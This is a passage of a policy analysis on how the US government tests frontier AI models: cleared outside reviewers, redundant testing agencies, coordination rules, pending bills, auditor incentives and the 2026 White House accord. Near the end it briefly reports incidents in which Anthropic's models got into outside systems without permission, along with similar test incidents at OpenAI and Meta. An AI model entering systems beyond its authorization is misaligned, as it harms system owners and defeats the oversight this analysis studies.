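Outside experts with security clearances could check results that have to stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. The order makes Treasury and CISA joint leads on the benchmark, so the NSA does not set the standard alone, but they have fewer people able to challenge it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluations. These centers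 have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

The centers would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government. Under the proposal, the Pentagon would select them, and several already work for the agencies whose tests they would check. A center that embarrassed the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. Reviewers who report to Congress would have less to fear. For example, the three physicists who examined nuclear weapon safety in 1990 worked for Congress, had access to secret information, and published conclusions the armed services disliked.

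The NSA and NIST have used outside reviewers with security clearances before, with mixed results. In 1993, the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. The NSA kept the chip's encryption method, Skipjack, secret. To reassure the public, the government let five cryptographers examine Skipjack, and they found no significant risk that anyone would soon break it. Many critics were not persuaded, partly because they could not repeat the review. The government declassified Skipjack in 1998, and public researchers have found no practical way to break the full version.

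The five reviewers therefore seem to have been right about Skipjack, but their report did not cover the rest of the system. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could defeat the part that let officials listen in. The chip checked this part with a code only 16 bits long, so a computer could try tens of thousands of false values until one passed. Cleared reviewers of the hacking benchmark could make a similar mistake if they saw only its questions and answers. They would also need to see how testers ran the model, what the testers counted as a success and which results they left out.

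## One tester or several, and where to put them

Each agency that might test AI models has some reason to misjudge them. Congress or the president could give the whole job to the least biased agency, or have several agencies test the same models and catch one another's mistakes. Using several agencies costs more than using one, and in some conditions they also do a worse job.

### The case for overlapping agencies

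The political scientist Martin Landau opened a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, with the story of a flight that had rudder trouble. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the plane. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they have many spare and overlapping parts, and he thought the same could be true of governments. Reformers usually wanted to abolish any office that duplicated another's work. Landau pointed out that the Constitution duplicates work on purpose, with two chambers of Congress, separate branches, and overlapping state and federal powers.

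He also argued that duplication helps officials learn. When nobody knows the best approach, he wanted agencies to try several competing strategies separately, because every plan is an experiment that needs a comparison. In an organization with only the minimum number of parts, he wrote, "error could not be detected." Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes the passage and applies it to the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon committed to one plane for decades and so had no alternative to judge it against.

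AI testing is in a similar position, since nobody yet knows how long a model should get to break into a program or which dangers matter most. If CAISI and the NSA test the same model in different ways and get different scores, they have a reason to look for a mistake, and a single tester would not get that warning.

### A worked example

Suppose two agencies test the same models, each misses 20 percent of the dangerous ones, and the government acts on an alarm from either agency. If the agencies' mistakes are independent, only 4 percent of the dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2) get past both agencies.

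Now suppose both agencies use the same benchmark, which cannot detect 10 percent of the dangerous models. A hacking benchmark, for example, would miss a model that is dangerous only because of the information it can give about biological viruses. Each agency still misses 20 percent of the dangerous models overall, so it misses one in nine of the ones the benchmark can detect. Together they miss 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)², or about 11 percent.

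The agencies might also count on each other and cut their own tests short. If each then misses 45 percent of the dangerous models, about 20 percent will get past both (0.45 × 0.45). The government would be paying for two testers but catching only about as many dangerous models as one careful tester would.

| Testers | Each misses | All miss |
|---|---|---|
| One careful agency | 20% | 20% |
| Two agencies with independent errors | 20% | 4% |
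| Two agencies with the same blind spot | 20% | 11% |
| Two agencies that rely on each other | 45% | 20% |

In this example, a different kind of test would help more than a third agency with the same blind spot. Adding the third agency would lower the joint misses only from 11.1 to 10.1 percent. Halving the blind spot would lower them to 7.4 percent with just two agencies, if each still missed 20 percent overall.

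More testers also raise more false alarms. If two agencies each wrongly flag 10 percent of safe models, and these errors are independent too, together they will flag 19 percent (1 − 0.9²). Suppose 100 out of 2,000 models are dangerous. A second independent agency would catch 16 more dangerous models but would also flag 171 more safe ones. Even if its tests were free, adding it would be worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model did at least about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm.

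The government could instead act only when both agencies raise an alarm. False alarms would fall to 1 percent, but the government would fail to act on 36 percent of dangerous models (1 − 0.8²). The political scientist Larry Heimann described this trade-off in a 1993 article on the *Challenger* disaster. NASA could launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one, and extra checks that make one mistake less likely can make the other more likely. As a compromise for AI, the government could treat a single alarm as a reason for further tests rather than for a delay.

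### How a second tester can make the first one careless

Landau's comparison with an airliner leaves out that officials, unlike spare parts, know when they are backups and can adjust how hard they work. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, built this into a mathematical model in which a political leader decides how many agencies should do a job, and the agencies choose their own policies or effort.

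Adding a second agency can make both agencies less careful. Suppose careful work lowers an agency's miss rate from 45 to 20 percent, and the agency considers the extra effort worthwhile only if it catches at least another 15 percent of the dangerous models. An agency working alone will be careful, because it catches another 25 percent. But if a second agency already catches 55 percent, care by the first catches only 25 percent of the 45 percent that the second misses, or about 11 percent of the dangerous models, so neither agency will make the effort.

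Ting found that adding agencies can help a leader when the existing ones don't share the leader's goals. It helps less if even one agency already shares them, and several agencies may then do worse than one would alone. A leader who can take the job away from an agency may not need a second one. Presidents can reassign most AI testing with a signature, so by this reasoning they may need less duplication than Congress or the public does.

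Agencies may work harder if they compete for credit. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly credited Britain's AISI with finding vulnerabilities, which gives other testers a reason to find some too. This incentive is weaker for classified work, because the public never learns who found what.

### Sagan's guards

Scott Sagan, who had studied nuclear accidents, applied similar reasoning to security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that this could backfire in three ways:

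- One added part can cause the whole system to fail. A second engine makes it less likely that a plane will lose all power, but it is also another engine that could catch fire and bring the plane down. Similarly, each additional guard might be working for the terrorists.
- Guards may make less effort because they expect their colleagues to act.
- People who feel safer may take more risks.

All three could happen in AI testing. If five agencies hold copies of an unreleased model, foreign spies have five places to steal it from. If each agency had a 2 percent chance of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 10 percent. A developer might also do less testing of its own because it expects the government to find any serious problems.

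Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the outcome depends heavily on numbers that nobody knew. In Sagan's illustration of the second problem, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with cases where each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops an attack.

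| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Times 0.85 each time | Times 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought multiplication more plausible, because many facilities around the world employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't find them useless. He also noted that extra guards can make their colleagues more effective. Guards at some American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might fight if there were more of them. A small testing office might likewise defend an unwelcome result more firmly if another agency had found the same thing.

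In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a guard force on a computer and found support for two of Sagan's three warnings. Infiltrators could make security worse as the force grew, and guards who relied on one another wasted effort and added to the damage. Overconfidence alone did not cause a failure, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation tests Sagan's logic but is not evidence about real guards, because Ghaffarzadegan had to choose the formulas for their behavior.

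Bunn suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already staged. Similarly, an independent team could secretly give a few AI models a known dangerous skill and mix them in with ordinary ones. If the NSA caught 80 percent of the altered models when it thought it was the only tester but 55 percent when it knew that CAISI was testing too, the government would have evidence of the problem Ting and Sagan described.

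### Ways for agencies to share the work

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, both law professors, dislike the word "redundancy" because agencies that work on the same problem rarely do exactly the same thing. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, distinguish four arrangements:

- Agencies do essentially the same job. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, and CAISI and the NSA both test models' hacking skills.
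- They do related parts of a larger job. The Food and Drug Administration regulates most foods, but the Agriculture Department regulates meat. Biden's 2024 memorandum divided much of AI testing in a similar way, by type of threat.
- They have different missions but have to cooperate. Park rangers and border agents share land along the Mexican border, and Treasury and the NSA share a benchmark.
- They must all approve something before it can happen, such as a power line across federal land. AI has no equivalent, because no agency has to approve a model.

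Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies is a good remedy for overlap. Congress combined the work of more than 40 agencies in the Department of Homeland Security, but disputes over drug and immigration cases continued. They also object that Congress rarely agrees to mergers, but this matters less for AI testing because a president could combine many of the mandates without Congress.

Freeman and Rossi prefer to make agencies consult each other, and they describe ways to do this, from weakest to strongest. The last column shows how each would apply to the NSA director's decision about which models Executive Order 14409 covers.

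| Method | Existing example | If CAISI and the NSA used it |
|---|---|---|
| Optional consultation | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may consult other agencies before registering a pesticide | The NSA could ask for CAISI's opinion |
| Required consultation | Agencies must consult wildlife officials about major projects that could harm endangered species | The NSA would have to ask |
| Required reply | The EPA must publish the Agriculture Department's comments on pesticide rules, with its own response | The NSA would have to answer CAISI's objections in writing |
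| Default position | Energy regulators must follow other agencies' advice on dam licenses unless it conflicts with the law | A model that CAISI flagged would be covered unless the NSA showed why it shouldn't be |
| Required agreement | The Interior Department needs the EPA's consent for rules on coal mining waste | A model would be covered only if both agencies agreed |

The order requires consultation, but CAISI isn't on the list of those the director must consult. Requiring agreement raised missed dangers to 36 percent in the worked example, even though it sounds like the safest option. Requiring a reply would do more good with fewer drawbacks, because the NSA could still make the decision but could not ignore a disagreement.

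A required reply would probably be weaker in AI testing than in Freeman and Rossi's examples. The EPA takes comments seriously partly because a court can overturn a rule that the agency defends badly. Courts have little to review when companies join a framework voluntarily and the thresholds are secret. The NSA could send its replies to the congressional intelligence committees instead of publishing them, but this would help only if the committees read them.

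Agencies also write their own agreements with each other, usually called memoranda of understanding. In 1954 the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would bring a case over a prescription drug advertisement. Courts generally can't enforce these agreements, and Freeman and Rossi found no central collection of them. An agreement between unequal agencies can favor the stronger one, as NIST's agreement with the NSA on computer security did in 1989.

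Close coordination can also make agencies' tests too similar. If CAISI and the NSA agree on one benchmark, they save money and developers face fewer requests, but both agencies miss the same problems. They could avoid this by designing and running their tests separately and comparing results only afterward.

### Five places to put the tester

Several proposals would change who tests AI models. Each would reduce some of the pressures on testers and add others.

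| Design | Main pressure it would reduce | Main pressure it would add or keep | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI written into law, for now inside NIST (AI Security and Innovation Act) | Presidents could no longer abolish its mandate with a signature | Commerce would still promote the industry | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| CAISI outside NIST but inside Commerce, licensing private auditors (Great American AI Act) | Dependence on a small government staff | Auditors might want to please the companies that hire them | Discussion draft in July 2026, not introduced |
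| Testing program in the Energy Department (Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act) | Commerce's interest in sales, and companies' freedom to refuse tests | Energy uses and promotes AI too, and keeps much of its work secret | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| Federally funded laboratory for Commerce | Low pay and slow hiring | The laboratory would depend on Commerce for its contract | Proposal by a private group |
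| White House control | Disputes between agencies | Political pressure on results | Partly in effect, informally |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

Transformer reported that the AI Security and Innovation Act would mostly let CAISI continue its current work, with slightly more money and a firmer legal basis. That security could help CAISI recruit staff, who would otherwise be joining an office that might disappear. But listing an agency's duties in law does not make anyone act on its findings. The act also might not have prevented the removal of Collin Burns as CAISI's director or the deletion of its web page about its agreements with companies.

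The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to a separate agency within the department. NIST gives CAISI some distance from politics and a reputation for careful measurement. A separate agency might get more attention from the secretary of commerce, but the secretary is also responsible for selling American AI abroad. Because of that conflict of interest, some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department. The Department of War would have a conflict of interest too, because it uses AI.

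### Auditors and who pays them

The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have CAISI license private organizations to audit models. Frontier developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow its advice. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Transformer reported that most Democrats thought this part too broad, which left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors have been trying to pass parts of it separately.

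Private auditors could pay higher salaries than the government and bring in a wider range of tests. But an auditor who is too strict might lose the client. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured this problem in a two-year experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

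The experiment is good evidence that the way clients hire and pay auditors affects what the auditors report. This problem could be harder to fix in AI testing, because an inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. If CAISI licensed the auditors, it could at least assign them to clients and repeat some of their tests.

### Energy, a new laboratory or the White House

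Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It is the only one of the three bills that would make government testing compulsory. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in an Energy Department program before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The program would cover misuse and also loss of human control, a danger that no American agency clearly has the job of testing for.

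The Energy Department has the secure laboratories for such work and less interest than Commerce in selling AI. But it also runs the Genesis Mission and has supercomputing agreements with AI companies. Hawley and Blumenthal's program could therefore face the kind of conflict the Atomic Energy Commission faced, unless Congress separated it from the department's AI projects.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a different way to get skilled testers. Commerce would sponsor a federally funded research center, a private organization that works for the government under a long-term contract, such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Such a center can pay more than the civil service. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the limit on most federal salaries, and senior researchers earn at least five times that limit.

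The federation suggests two sizes for the laboratory. A small version would have dozens of researchers and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the federation points to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centers have needed about 18 months to set up, so even the small version would take time. CAISI would oversee the laboratory and could exchange staff with it.

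The laboratory's researchers could publish their work and study hard problems for years, which would help them notice dangers that nobody measures yet. But the plan also has the laboratory help Commerce promote exports, so a researcher who found a serious flaw in an American model would work for a laboratory with an interest in selling that model. The proposal acknowledges other risks from past experience, including agencies that micromanage their centers or renew contracts without considering alternatives.

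The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed that existing centers check the NSA's classified tests, much as outside assessors check cloud computing services for the government. The two proposals are compatible. A laboratory working for Commerce and a center working for the Pentagon would have different sponsors to please, so their mistakes would more likely be independent.

White House control would settle disputes faster than any of these designs. Freeman and Rossi point out that the public blames the president when agencies work against each other, so he has a strong reason to coordinate them. Freeman had been a White House adviser on energy and climate, which gave her direct experience of such coordination but may have made her more sympathetic to it.

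The drawback is that all the testers could fail at once. If CAISI's staff answer to the White House, as they reportedly do informally, and the NSA's director answers to the president, one political decision could delay or soften both agencies' findings. This would have the same effect as a shared blind spot, even if the agencies used completely different tests.

### What the British institute can show

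Britain set up AISI in 2023 within its science and technology ministry, which is civilian and also promotes the country's technology industry. Like CAISI, AISI can't block a model. It has more than three times CAISI's staff and several times its budget. Transformer reports that it also has more influence over the rest of its government, for example by informing regulators.

AISI also has close ties to British intelligence and the prime minister. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. A rough American equivalent would be a CAISI that stayed in Commerce but had a former NSA official as director and a chief technologist who also advised the president.

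The British example shows that a civilian tester can work closely with an intelligence agency and still get access to companies' unreleased models. But GCHQ advises the institute and supplies people without running it, so the example doesn't disprove the warning from Commerce's supporters that companies would withhold models from tests run by intelligence agencies.

The comparison can't show that AISI's design made it better at finding flaws. Its larger budget, good hiring or support from the prime minister could also explain that. Most frontier developers are also American, so a harsh finding harms Britain less. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good if the United States could do what AISI does, but differences between the two systems of government could make AISI's structure hard to copy.

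Joint tests would be more informative. If CAISI and AISI separately tested the same model with the same computing power and deadline, differences in their findings would better reflect their skill and methods. If Congress gave CAISI a budget as large as AISI's without moving it, researchers could also see how much of the gap disappeared.

AISI already gives the United States some of the benefits of a second tester. A president can't cut its budget or replace its director, so its errors should be more independent of American politics than those of another American agency. But the two institutes have agreed to share research and testing, which could lead them to overlook the same dangers.

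### The companies' accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of protection at each company:

1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
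2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord covers more dangers than the government's hacking benchmark does. It addresses models that break into systems by themselves, after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without permission and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents during their own tests. Microsoft, which agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, has not signed the accord.

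The accord creates no legal duties, though it says the measures might eventually become law. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

On December 3, members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on dates. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

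It is also unclear what the auditors will examine. Under the accord, they are to assess whether a company's controls work, while the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to monitoring "model safety." These could be quite different jobs. An auditor of controls might confirm that a company ran its biological tests on schedule without checking whether the tests were any good. To audit model safety, the auditor would need access to the model, enough computing power to test it and staff who understand biology.

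The companies are hiring their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did, and the published commitments do not include random assignment or a common fund. Reputation might keep the auditors honest, since an auditor that approved a model shortly before a disaster could lose its other clients. But few organizations can test frontier models. If several companies hire the same one, any danger its methods miss could go unnoticed at all those companies.

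Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of each company's board. The auditors would be a more useful check on CAISI and the NSA if those agencies also saw the reports. Otherwise, when an auditor finds a danger that both agencies missed, the government may learn of it only if the company decides to pass it on.
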